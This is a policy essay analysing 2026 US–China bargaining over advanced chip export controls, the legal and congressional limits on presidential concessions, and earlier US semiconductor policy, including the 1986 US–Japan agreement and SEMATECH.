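Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. China pledged at the summit to buy Boeing aircraft, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that Chinese-owned companies outside China needed licences for advanced chips. The guidance did not ease Chinese access to these chips, despite the aircraft pledge.

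There were good domestic reasons for the date. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials worried Chinese firms had already acquired the chips through subsidiaries abroad. *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026) describes another source of confusion, a 12 May decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress. The office decided that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule, so Commerce had to submit it to Congress before it could formally take effect.

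The guidance came out on a Sunday, which Rosenbaum and Levitt call rare, so officials seem to have been in a hurry by then. They may still have waited until the summit was over. Negotiations can delay a control this way without changing its terms, and in this case China would have gained only a few weeks. BIS also limited the disruption to "bona fide" data-centre operators by letting them keep using their existing chips until further notice.

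China reacted mildly. On 4 June its commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and urged it to correct its "wrong practices" (闫, 2026, *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*). The ministry's spokesperson did not threaten a countermeasure.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to extend the truce by two months and left tariffs, rare-earth supplies and technology restrictions for later talks, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). Bessent said China was meeting its soybean commitment but was behind on a promise to buy $17 billion of other farm goods. American officials also complained about rare-earth deliveries. The extension kept the existing bargain in place while these disputes continued.

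CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit also produced a channel for handling AI incidents and a commitment to continue working through a new Board of Trade, but no major breakthroughs. The main change to export controls that followed was the affiliates extension, which only preserved an earlier concession.

The remote-access rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. EconoTimes reports that the meeting produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology. The rule tightened controls substantially, since the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad.

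The November rule was probably not meant as leverage for Shenzhen, because no American official seems to have offered to withdraw it in exchange for anything. A negotiator would normally make clear what the other side could do to get a rule lifted, as Lutnick did when he connected the design-software controls with magnets. The Nvidia scandal and the months of drafting explain why the rule arrived even without a bargain.

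### China's answer to the November rule

On 17 November, China's foreign ministry said the rule went against "common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

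Neither ministry identified the promise that the United States had supposedly broken. The published truce terms contain no American commitment to stop adding controls, so the complaint was either rhetorical or referred to a private promise. Such a promise from Trump to Xi would fit the year without Entity List additions, but Lutnick's fear of a trade war could explain the lack of additions just as well.

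A week later China extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States from 27 November 2026 to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China had imposed the ban in December 2024 in response to Biden's new chip controls, and it could easily have retaliated again by letting the suspension expire, without announcing anything new. It kept a separate ban on exports of military-related goods to American military users, so it also has controls that the truce didn't cover.

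This suspension was originally due to end 17 days after the other parts of the truce, and China extended both by two months, so the gap remains. The extension gives China a second chance, in January, to decide whether to respond to the November rule.

Chinese experts said the decision showed patience. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that different American agencies had "different practices" and that China still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and retained a "re-escalation switch". Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang returned to Nvidia, but might have announced it early to send Trump a signal. The Straits Times found no evidence that the extension and Huang's return were connected.

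China's restraint weakens the argument that Washington must limit chip controls to keep China exporting minerals. The United States restricted a major source of Chinese computing power, and China still extended the truce. But Zhou said China's response would depend on how much American measures hurt its interests, especially its companies, so China may still retaliate later.

### What Washington did not trade

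The controls on chipmaking equipment and the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China stayed in place through all of these negotiations. In its October 2025 statement, MOFCOM complained specifically about American controls on "semiconductor equipment and chips". Beijing then negotiated with much of the world's rare-earth supply as leverage, and its controls on foreign-made goods were due to take effect on 1 December. It won a suspension of the affiliates rule but no published concession on chipmaking equipment or Blackwell.

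The gallium ban is another good test of whether US controls moved with the negotiations. China imposed the ban in response to the December 2024 US controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory. A year later China suspended it, but the United States did not promise to lift those controls in return.

As of December 2026 the equipment controls remain in place, and the pressure in Washington is to tighten them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) lists the MATCH bill, which concerns chipmaking equipment, among the legislation still to come. The earlier changes for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC affected foreign-owned plants and did not open the market to Chinese chipmakers.

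Trump has been less consistent about Blackwell. In Shenzhen he told Fox News that he might allow sales in two or three years, once newer processors had arrived, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026). Only the start of that period falls within his term, which ends in January 2029. By 29 November he was telling reporters that China should not have Blackwell, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026). In early December he said that two forthcoming Nvidia chips would surpass it and that China should not get access, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026). The ban on sales has therefore held, but Trump first described it as temporary and then as a plain refusal.

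A government with a doctrine would keep such a core of controls, but so might one that bargained over everything, if nobody had offered enough. Outsiders can't see the rejected offers, so they have to judge between the two by how much pressure the controls withstood and what officials said would change them.

The evidence favours a doctrine for chipmaking equipment. The US kept its equipment controls in place when China applied its greatest pressure in October 2025, and no official has publicly said what the US would accept in exchange for loosening them. The controls also have support both from those who want to deny China advanced chips and from those who want to keep it dependent on American technology. The main reason for doubt is that the administration restricted chip design software, which also helps China develop its own chips, and then lifted the restrictions within about two months,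 so American officials don't treat every technology used to develop chips as non-negotiable.

In Shenzhen, Trump made Blackwell sales to China conditional on the arrival of better American chips and did not ask China for anything. That is close to the dependence doctrine. But he had already discussed a weakened Blackwell while talking about deals with Nvidia, and he changed his emphasis within days of leaving Shenzhen. His position looks more like a preference he has kept so far than a commitment.

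The truce's January deadlines will provide more evidence of whether the US will bargain over its chip controls. If the two sides only extend the pause in China's mineral controls and the suspension of the affiliates rule, outsiders will learn little. If China offers to end its April 2025 rare-earth controls in return for access to chipmaking machines, the US will have to decide whether to negotiate over its controls on those machines.

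## What the law and Congress allow a president to trade

If China offers to end its April 2025 rare-earth controls in return for chipmaking machines, very little in American law would stop Trump from accepting. The Export Control Reform Act lists purposes for export controls but mostly leaves the President to decide which controls serve them. Charging a company for an export licence is legally riskier, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that would stop the President from bargaining away controls on some chips and machines.

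### Why courts rarely review chip controls

The Administrative Procedure Act, in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it. People harmed by the final rule can ask a court to strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency that reverses itself normally has to give the court a reason.

Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for rulemaking and hearings (sections 553 to 559) and from its provisions for judicial review (sections 701 to 706), according to the official text on govinfo, the government's publishing site. The exceptions mainly protect people the government wants to fine.

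The exemption from judicial review makes bargaining much easier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the affiliates rule six weeks after deciding that national security required it, and an agency without the exemption would have struggled to defend that reversal in court. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales in January 2026, it cited the exemption and called its new licensing policy "discretionary". A company can therefore meet every published condition and still have no right to a licence.

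Companies can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers under the Act, but they rarely succeed. In 2020 BIS put a Chinese subsidiary of the Hong Kong shirtmaker Esquel on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. Esquel argued that the Act did not allow listings on human-rights grounds. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against Esquel in 2022, because a challenger must show that officials violated a clear and specific command in the statute. The Act contains few such commands, and its conflicting purposes can support almost any decision.

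Restoring judicial review would not do much to stop concessions to Beijing. A plaintiff in federal court has to show that it has been harmed itself. A company that loses sales to a new control can do that easily, whereas a citizen who thinks selling H200s endangers the country usually can't. Courts would therefore hear many more challenges to tighter controls than to looser ones.

Congress can still cancel a rule by joint resolution under the Congressional Review Act, a later part of Title 5 that the exemption does not cover. The Government Accountability Office relied on this law in its May 2026 decision about the diffusion rule. But the President can veto the resolution, so Congress would usually need two-thirds of both houses to cancel a rule he wants.

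### Whether the government may charge for a licence

The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". Southern delegates wanted this clause in 1787 because their states depended on exporting crops, which they feared Congress would tax.

The Supreme Court has applied the Export Clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the government defended a charge of 0.125 percent of the value of cargo passing through American ports as a user fee for maintaining harbours. The justices unanimously held that the charge was a tax when applied to exports, because a user fee has to match the services an exporter uses, and the value of cargo doesn't measure that.

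Critics of the 15 percent share of H20 revenue had a good argument from this clause. The payment can't plausibly be a charge for services, because it would be a thousand times as large on a $1 billion sale as on a $1 million sale, while reviewing the larger application would not cost a thousand times as much.

The administration's best reply is that a tax is compulsory, while Nvidia agreed to pay. Its defenders can argue that since the government may refuse a licence, it may also grant one on terms the company accepts. But this argument would leave little of the Constitution's ban on export taxes, because Congress could prohibit wheat exports on security grounds and then let officials sell farmers permission to ship. Courts have often held that the government may not use a permit to obtain something the Constitution bars it from demanding, and they would probably apply that principle here.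 Trump's public description of the money as the price of a release would not help the government's case.

Critics also relied on the 2018 Act. According to the text on govinfo, "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. This arguably applies to Nvidia, because "in connection with" is a broad phrase and a Congress that forbade even small filing fees is unlikely to have meant to allow a charge of hundreds of millions of dollars. The counterargument is that the sentence covers the handling of an application and does not mention the licence itself. A court could reasonably accept either reading, so the constitutional argument is stronger.

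No court seems to have ruled on the 15 percent share by early December 2026, but that is little evidence either way about whether it was lawful, because nobody with a clear right to sue has much reason to do so. Nvidia and AMD would have had to challenge the arrangement that let them back into the Chinese market and oppose the president who could shut them out again. As of late August 2025, there was also no published regulation to challenge.

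### How an export charge became an import tariff

For the H200, the administration found a legally safer arrangement. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, so Nvidia would ordinarily ship it to China without sending it through the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, a direct shipment from Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. Only exports from the United States get case-by-case review, and the required laboratory test must take place there.

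A chip that travels this way arrives as an import, which the government may tax. On 14 January 2026, the day before the rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation that put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow class of advanced chips, including the H200. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempted chips intended for American data centres and several other domestic uses.

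The money therefore comes from customs duty on imports, not from a fee for the licence. The rule's summary does not list payment among the conditions for case-by-case review. This arrangement largely avoids the ban on application fees. Washington should also have already collected its share on the H200s that were stuck in Hong Kong, because the duty is due when a chip enters the United States, whether or not Beijing later admits it.

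Opponents can still argue that the tariff is effectively an export tax. In *Cornell v. Coyne* (1904), the Supreme Court held that exporters must pay general taxes on all similar goods, but it did not allow taxes on exporting itself. A tariff that exempts chips for American data centres falls largely on exported chips. American customs law also ordinarily refunds 99 percent of the duty on imported goods that are later exported, so the tariff raises significant revenue only if the government withholds that refund. The security reasoning is also odd, because a law about dangerous imports ends up taxing chips that are re-exported.

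The government can answer that the duty is due before any export begins, and that courts have long deferred to presidents on section 232. The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against Trump's emergency tariffs concerned a different statute. The testing requirement also has a real purpose, though it doesn't fully explain why whole batches go through America. The laboratory may test a sample of each batch, and it could choose that sample in Taiwan. Bringing the whole batch to America makes it harder to swap chips after the test, but also makes all of them taxable.

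The tariff would probably survive a challenge more easily than the 15 percent share. It is also less like a private bargain, because Trump published it and it applies to any importer of the listed chips, whereas he and Huang haggled over the share.

### What the bills would take from the President

Congress first tried to limit chip sales by statute through the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling to China. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove it from the annual defence bill in 2025. The H200 rule soon included a similar condition on American supply, but BIS can drop that condition at any time without Congress, which it could not have done if the GAIN AI Act had imposed it.

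In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add three other measures to the next defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The measures still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, and the House could vote that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

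| Bill | What it would take from the President | Position on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | The choice to let China buy ahead of American customers | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill; not among the three chip bills in the 2026 text |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | The power to allow Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months | In the House's final text |
| Chip Security Act | The choice of whether to make companies track their chips | In the House's final text |
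| MATCH Act | The freedom to leave several advanced chipmaking tools uncontrolled | In the House's final text, in a softened form |
| Remote Access Security Act | Very little; it would extend his powers to rented computing | Passed by the House as a separate bill; the defence text has its own remote-access requirement |

The AI OVERWATCH Act would legally require Trump to keep refusing Blackwell sales, but for less time than he has suggested. If he signed the bill in December 2026, the 18-month ban would end in June 2028, while the two or three years he mentioned in Shenzhen would end in November 2028 at the earliest. The ban would mainly stop him from allowing Blackwell sales sooner in return for something Beijing or Nvidia offered, though he could still allow sales of the H200.

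The defence text also gives Congress power over advanced chip exports more generally, though this may matter less than the ban, because a power to object does little to constrain a president who can veto the objection. As first written, the AI OVERWATCH Act would require officials to notify Congress before licensing certain chips, and Congress could block the licence by joint resolution. Large arms sales work much the same way. In 2019 both houses voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump vetoed the resolutions, and the Senate failed to override him.

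The MATCH Act deals with chipmaking equipment, the part of American policy that has changed least in negotiations. Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the final version was weaker than the original. It would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that companies may now export to China. If the bill became law, Trump could not offer those tools in exchange for minerals in January. American diplomats would also lose some flexibility with the Netherlands and Japan, because they could not offer exemptions from the ban as an incentive.

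The Chip Security Act would give the government better information about where chips go, but officials would still have to act on it, and Commerce was slow to act on Megaspeed.

The 2018 Act covers exports of goods, software and technology but does not clearly cover renting a computer. BIS's November rule gets around this by restricting chips sent to data centres that serve Chinese companies. Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would allow, but not require, BIS to control the renting itself. According to McGuire, the defence bill would make Commerce require licences for remote access. The Cloud Security Act, a more modest proposal from June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

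Attaching these measures to the defence bill makes them harder to veto. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days.

### The hearing of 3 December 2026

The Nvidia scandal gave the bills much of their momentum. In mid-November the Banking Committee asked Huang and Lutnick to testify or face subpoenas (Pringle, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*). Lutnick then backed out, and Scott suggested he might subpoena him (ABC News, 2026, *GOP Senate chair floats subpoena after Lutnick backs out of appearance*).

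Huang appeared before the committee on 3 December. Scott opened by saying that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said one of the main questions was why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang denied sharing sensitive information.

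During the hearing, the committee authorised Scott to subpoena Lutnick if he failed to testify on 17 December. Republican Thom Tillis had pushed for this, and nobody audibly opposed it in the voice vote. *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing* (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026) calls the scandal one of the few issues on which Senate Republicans have broadly defied Trump.

The most important new claim came from Andy Kim, a Democratic senator, who said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had testified the day before to having direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out. Kim also said that Teter had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. This is one senator's summary of testimony, and agencies often consult companies about technical rules. But if his account is accurate, some of the companies that the controls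 restrict saw drafts that the American public had no right to see or comment on. Congress justified the exemption from notice and comment by the need for speed and secrecy, but in that case the exemption would not have kept the rules secret from the companies they targeted.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. The clearest change will be their power to demand documents. The senior Democrats on the House Judiciary and Foreign Affairs committees asked Lutnick for records on the Megaspeed investigation by 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). They could only ask while in the minority, but as chairs they could issue subpoenas and might learn what officials offered Beijing in 2025. A Democratic Senate could also hold up nominees for Commerce posts until it got answers.

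Legislation may change less. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats were already pressing Trump on export controls when Xi visited in September. But Republicans lead several of the efforts to tighten the controls, and any new bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house to override his veto.

### Executive discretion or binding rules

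The best argument for leaving chip controls to the executive is that chips change faster than statutes. Nvidia designed the A800 around the October 2022 limits, and BIS took a year to close the gap. Congress might have taken much longer, and it could not easily correct a badly chosen statutory threshold. Statutory restrictions can also outlive their purpose. In 1974 Congress tied trade with the Soviet Union to its citizens' freedom to emigrate, and it did not lift that condition for Russia until 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union ended.

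A president also needs something to offer in negotiations. If a statute had required the 2025 controls on chip-design software, carmakers might have waited longer for Chinese magnets while Congress debated amending the law.

Supporters of binding rules can reply that a negotiator sometimes gains from being unable to concede, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If Beijing knows that Trump cannot legally deliver Blackwell chips, it has no reason to withhold magnets to get them. This works only if Beijing believes the law will hold, and China might still withhold magnets to punish Congress for passing it. But a credible law would reduce the incentive Beijing has had since 2025 to threaten supplies whenever it dislikes an American rule.

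Discretion also makes it harder for companies to plan. On 20 November Trump said his administration would impose "tremendous penalties" on companies that put data centres in other countries. He gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials, according to EconoTimes. BIS had just published a rule that lets many such data centres operate under licence, so companies could not tell which policy to follow.

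Congress could reasonably protect the few controls it does not want traded and leave BIS to set the technical limits on everything else. A temporary Blackwell ban comes fairly close to this, because Congress would have to reconsider it when it expired. The case for judges or legislators setting TPP thresholds is much weaker. But none of the chip measures that Shepardson and Freifeld describe would settle whether a president may charge for access to the Chinese market, so Trump could sign the defence bill and still ask for a larger share of the revenue from the next chip he allows Nvidia to sell.

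## Earlier industrial policy: military purchases, trade agreements and SEMATECH

For most of the chip industry's first four decades, the US government did more to shape what American companies could make than to restrict their sales. It bought their first products, negotiated with Japan on their behalf and later paid for some of their research. It also kept technology from the Soviet bloc under a largely separate policy. Military purchases followed fairly steady rules, while trade policy was a series of bargains with a close ally.

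### Chips for missiles and the Moon

Bell Telephone Laboratories (Bell Labs), the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, invented the transistor in 1947 without military funding. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988) reports that Bell Labs feared the armed forces would classify the device and told them only a week before announcing it. But the military wanted the technology to spread. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) describes a 1951 symposium on transistors at Bell Labs for 139 people from industry, 121 from the military and 41 from universities. The military helped pay to distribute 3,000 copies of the proceedings. In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust suit and began licensing its semiconductor patents to anyone at nominal rates, so new companies could enter the business cheaply.

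The integrated circuit, which combines many components on one piece of semiconductor, also came from private research. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated one in 1958. The Army, Navy and Air Force were each funding their own attempts to shrink electronics, but none was pursuing Kilby's approach. The government was thus a very early buyer of a technology it had not picked in advance. In 1962 the space agency NASA announced that the guidance computer for its Apollo Moon missions would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. IBM, the chipmakers' largest private customer, had decided against them for its new line of computers.

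The Apollo computer took 200,000 chips at $20 to $30 each, according to Computer History Museum's *1962*, and by 1965 the Minuteman programme was buying even more. Slomovic's figures for American sales of integrated circuits, with estimates for the first three years, divide as follows:

| Year | Government share | Bought by the government ($ million) | Bought by everyone else ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
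| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 |

The government bought more every year, but its share fell because commercial sales grew much faster, from about $1 million in 1963 to nearly $200 million in 1968. (Mowery gives a lower government share for 1965, 55 percent, but a very similar one for the end of the decade.)

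The early military orders helped create that commercial market. Mowery cites an estimate that the cost of making early semiconductor devices fell by 20 to 30 percent each time cumulative output doubled. At 25 percent, an eightfold increase in cumulative output would cut the cost of each device to about 42 percent of the original. The armed forces paid the high early prices, and commercial customers could buy once prices fell.

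The military also required each supplier to arrange a "second source", another American company that could make an identical part, so that a missile would not depend on one small company that might deliver late or go out of business. Because a chip's behaviour depends on how the factory makes it as well as on its circuit design, the first company had to share its designs and much of its manufacturing knowledge with a competitor. According to Slomovic, companies often found this useful. A new firm could reassure customers about an unfamiliar product by having an established company make it too, or could earn money as a second source while it developed its own products.

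These rules helped new firms more than research grants did. In 1959 new firms received 22 percent of federal research contracts for semiconductors but made 63 percent of sales. European defence ministries, by contrast, mostly bought from established suppliers.

The purchases look like doctrine, since the armed forces wanted small, reliable electronics and applied the second-source rule to their suppliers generally. But the doctrine was about weapons, and it is less clear how far officials meant to build a commercial industry. *An Existential Entrepreneur*, a history of the American military and microcircuitry, credits the military with deliberate "large-scale market-making". This is convincing for the components the military needed, but the commercial market that soon overtook military demand was probably more of a welcome side effect.

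The approach stopped working once the government became a minor customer. By 1978 it was buying only about 10 percent of integrated circuits, and military chips had fallen behind commercial ones. The Defense Department responded with a programme to develop very fast chips for weapons. The department planned to spend six years and a little over $200 million on it, but the programme took ten years and cost nearly $900 million. Mowery concludes that it failed to meet its objectives.

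Security rules were one of the programme's problems. The department restricted exports and commercial use of the results so that the Soviet Union could not copy them. Intel refused to take part, partly because of these restrictions. Participants complained that Japanese companies would gain in commercial markets while the best American technology stayed in weapons. Nvidia now makes a similar complaint about export controls on China.

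### The contest with Japan

According to Irwin (1996), in *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry*, American companies' share of the world market for DRAM, the working memory in computers, fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent by 1986, when Japanese companies had 75 percent. Irwin is critical of the trade policy that followed. He had worked for the President's Council of Economic Advisers, whose economists doubted the industry's case, but he relies heavily for the inside story on Clyde Prestowitz, a Commerce Department official who championed the industry, so his account draws on both sides.

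American chipmakers complained that Japanese companies were "dumping" chips, or selling them abroad at unfairly low prices, and that Japan's market was closed to them. Washington's first response was confused. In 1982 the Commerce Department warned Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that it might monitor the prices of Japanese chips. MITI told the Japanese companies, which then exported less. A few months later the Justice Department began investigating whether the same companies were colluding to raise prices.

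A slump in 1985 got the industry more attention. The price of a 256-kilobit memory chip fell from about $31 in early 1984 to $3 by the middle of 1985, and most American producers abandoned DRAM. In June 1985 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby, filed a petition under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the government to retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. Ten days later Micron, a small Idaho company that made only memory chips, filed a dumping complaint. In December the Commerce Department opened another dumping case without a company's request. Prestowitz had recommended this "to get some negotiating leverage". He explained his motive only afterwards, as Bessent did with the H20, but in Prestowitz's case the agreement that followed supports the explanation.

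The evidence for the complaints was weaker than the political debate suggested. The Commerce Department preliminarily found that Japanese companies were dumping the newer DRAMs by an average of about 40 percent. But it compared their prices with its own estimate of costs plus a profit, so a company could make money on a chip and still be found to be dumping it. Japan's share of American consumption of the older 64-kilobit chips had also fallen, from 23.6 percent in 1984 to 13.5 percent in 1985. The association could not name a current government barrier to the Japanese market. It pointed out that the American share of that market had stayed near 10 percent for a decade after Japan removed its formal restrictions in 1975.

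Commerce and the trade representative were sympathetic to the petition. The National Security Council opposed trade action against an important ally, and the Defense Department stayed neutral, partly because some of its officials wanted cheap Japanese chips. In the 2026 dispute over Megaspeed, by contrast, the defence secretary and the national security adviser pressed for restrictions while Commerce held back. The security officials who considered the earlier petition had reason to be lenient because Japan was on the American side in the Cold War.

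### The 1986 agreement and the 1987 tariffs

The United States and Japan reached a deal on 30 July 1986, days before large dumping duties were due to become final. The United States suspended the dumping cases on the newer memory chips. In return, each Japanese company would report its costs, which Commerce would use every quarter to set a minimum price for the company's American sales. Japan would also monitor its companies' prices in other countries.

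The market-access terms were vaguer. Japan publicly promised to encourage its companies to buy foreign chips. In a secret letter, it also acknowledged the American industry's "expectation" that foreign-owned companies would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years, and said this was achievable. The American trade office kept the letter even from other agencies. Japan could therefore deny that it had promised anything, and the United States could not publish the letter it was holding Japan to.

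American negotiators bargained with Japan by threatening duties and retaliation, and offering to drop them in return for higher prices and more sales. They told Japan that the cabinet was ready to retaliate, which was apparently a bluff. Industry representatives often waited in the next room to say which terms they could accept.

Japan then had to raise the prices that private companies charged. MITI could do this only by pressing them to produce and export less, so American officials who believed in free trade had in effect asked Japan to organise a cartel. Chips remained cheaper in Asia than in the United States, and traders reportedly smuggled them in through Canada and Mexico. A car boot could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip could bring in $50,000 a trip.

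In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. His administration attributed $135 million of the total to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress in the Japanese market. It chose goods that American customers could mostly buy elsewhere. It lifted the tariffs on $51 million of the goods in June, before a summit of the leading industrial countries, and on another $84 million in November, when it found that the dumping had stopped.

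The other $165 million remained until 1991, when the United States removed it in exchange for Japan agreeing to put the 20 percent figure in the text of a new agreement. The text also said the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The price floors were gone by then. IBM and other computer makers had formed their own lobby against them, and a panel under the world trade treaty had ruled against Japan's monitoring of prices in other countries.

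The tariffs resemble the 2025 controls on chip-design software, since officials imposed both to win concessions and removed them after getting those concessions. But American officials usually told Japan what conduct would end the tariffs, and they wanted concessions on chips, the subject of the dispute, rather than in an unrelated industry.

But the United States did not follow a consistent rule about when to make such deals. In 1992 Micron accused South Korean companies of dumping memory chips. In January 1993 South Korea offered an agreement much like Japan's, including price monitoring, measurable increases in sales of American chips and lower tariffs. The new Clinton administration said it wanted more agreements of this kind, but Commerce turned this one down because Micron expected high duties on its Korean rivals and opposed the deal. Micron had apparently decided the policy, but it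 gained much less than it had expected, because Samsung's duty fell from a preliminary 87.4 percent to 0.74 percent after the Korean companies supplied data on their costs.

### Effects on prices and market share

Memory prices normally fall quickly, but the price of a 256-kilobit DRAM rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. Irwin attributes this mainly to a surge in demand for computers, together with the production cuts that MITI had encouraged. EPROMs, another type of memory chip, had the same price floors but no similar jump in price, which suggests that the cuts mattered. American companies had never left the EPROM market, so Japanese producers had much less power to raise prices there.

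Much of the money went to the companies that the agreement was supposed to restrain. Japanese producers earned an estimated $1.2 billion in 1988 on one generation of DRAM. Baldwin (*The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, 1994) concludes that the price floors harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese companies made up about 90 percent of memory producers, and Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their foreign rivals because the floors did not apply in Japan.

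Irwin cites a rough calculation by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott that American chipmakers gained $260 million from the agreement, foreign chipmakers gained $835 million, and American buyers lost $1.2 billion. The agreement also added about 2,300 American semiconductor jobs, at a cost to buyers of more than $500,000 per job.

Laura Tyson, who later chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, took a more favourable view of the policy in *Who's Bashing Whom?* (1992). Two American companies clearly benefited. According to figures Irwin takes from her book, DRAM accounted for as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales grew sixfold in two years. But none of the companies that had left the DRAM business returned. Several of them planned a joint venture to make memory chips, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few computer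 makers would commit to buying from it.

The market-share target has a better record. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5 percent in the spring of 1986 to 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, then fell to about 18 percent the next year. Some of the rise could have happened anyway if Japanese customers had shifted towards chips that American companies made best, such as Intel's microprocessors. Irwin finds little support for that explanation in the detailed sales data and gives more credit to MITI's pressure and American companies' greater presence in Japan.

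Irwin and Tyson therefore disagree more about whether governments should set such targets than about whether this one increased sales. Irwin objects to governments fixing market shares, especially when nobody has identified a barrier to remove. Tyson thought a measurable target was defensible where informal barriers kept foreign companies out. The decade after 1975 favours her argument, since removing the formal barriers barely changed the American share. But Irwin is right that long-standing relationships between Japanese companies could explain this without government interference.

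### SEMATECH

In 1987, the US government agreed to help pay for SEMATECH, a research consortium. Its 14 founding members, including Intel, IBM and Micron, wanted to improve American chip manufacturing. The Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year, about half the budget, after its advisers warned that dependence on foreign chips endangered national security. Each member paid 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

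SEMATECH was closer to a doctrine than the trade agreement had been. It had a stated aim and a common formula for contributions, and the government did not ask another country for anything in return. But the aim proved hard to carry out. According to Mowery, members would not share their most valuable manufacturing knowledge with direct competitors, so SEMATECH turned to helping American toolmakers improve the machines that all the members bought.

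*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) examines whether SEMATECH made its members spend more or less on research. Some research helps competitors as well as the company that pays for it, so companies may do too little of it. If SEMATECH committed its members to do more of this research, their total spending should have risen, and a subsidy would make sense because outsiders benefited too. If it mainly saved its 14 members from running the same experiments separately, their spending should have fallen. In that case, Irwin and Klenow argue, the companies had enough reason to cooperate without public money.

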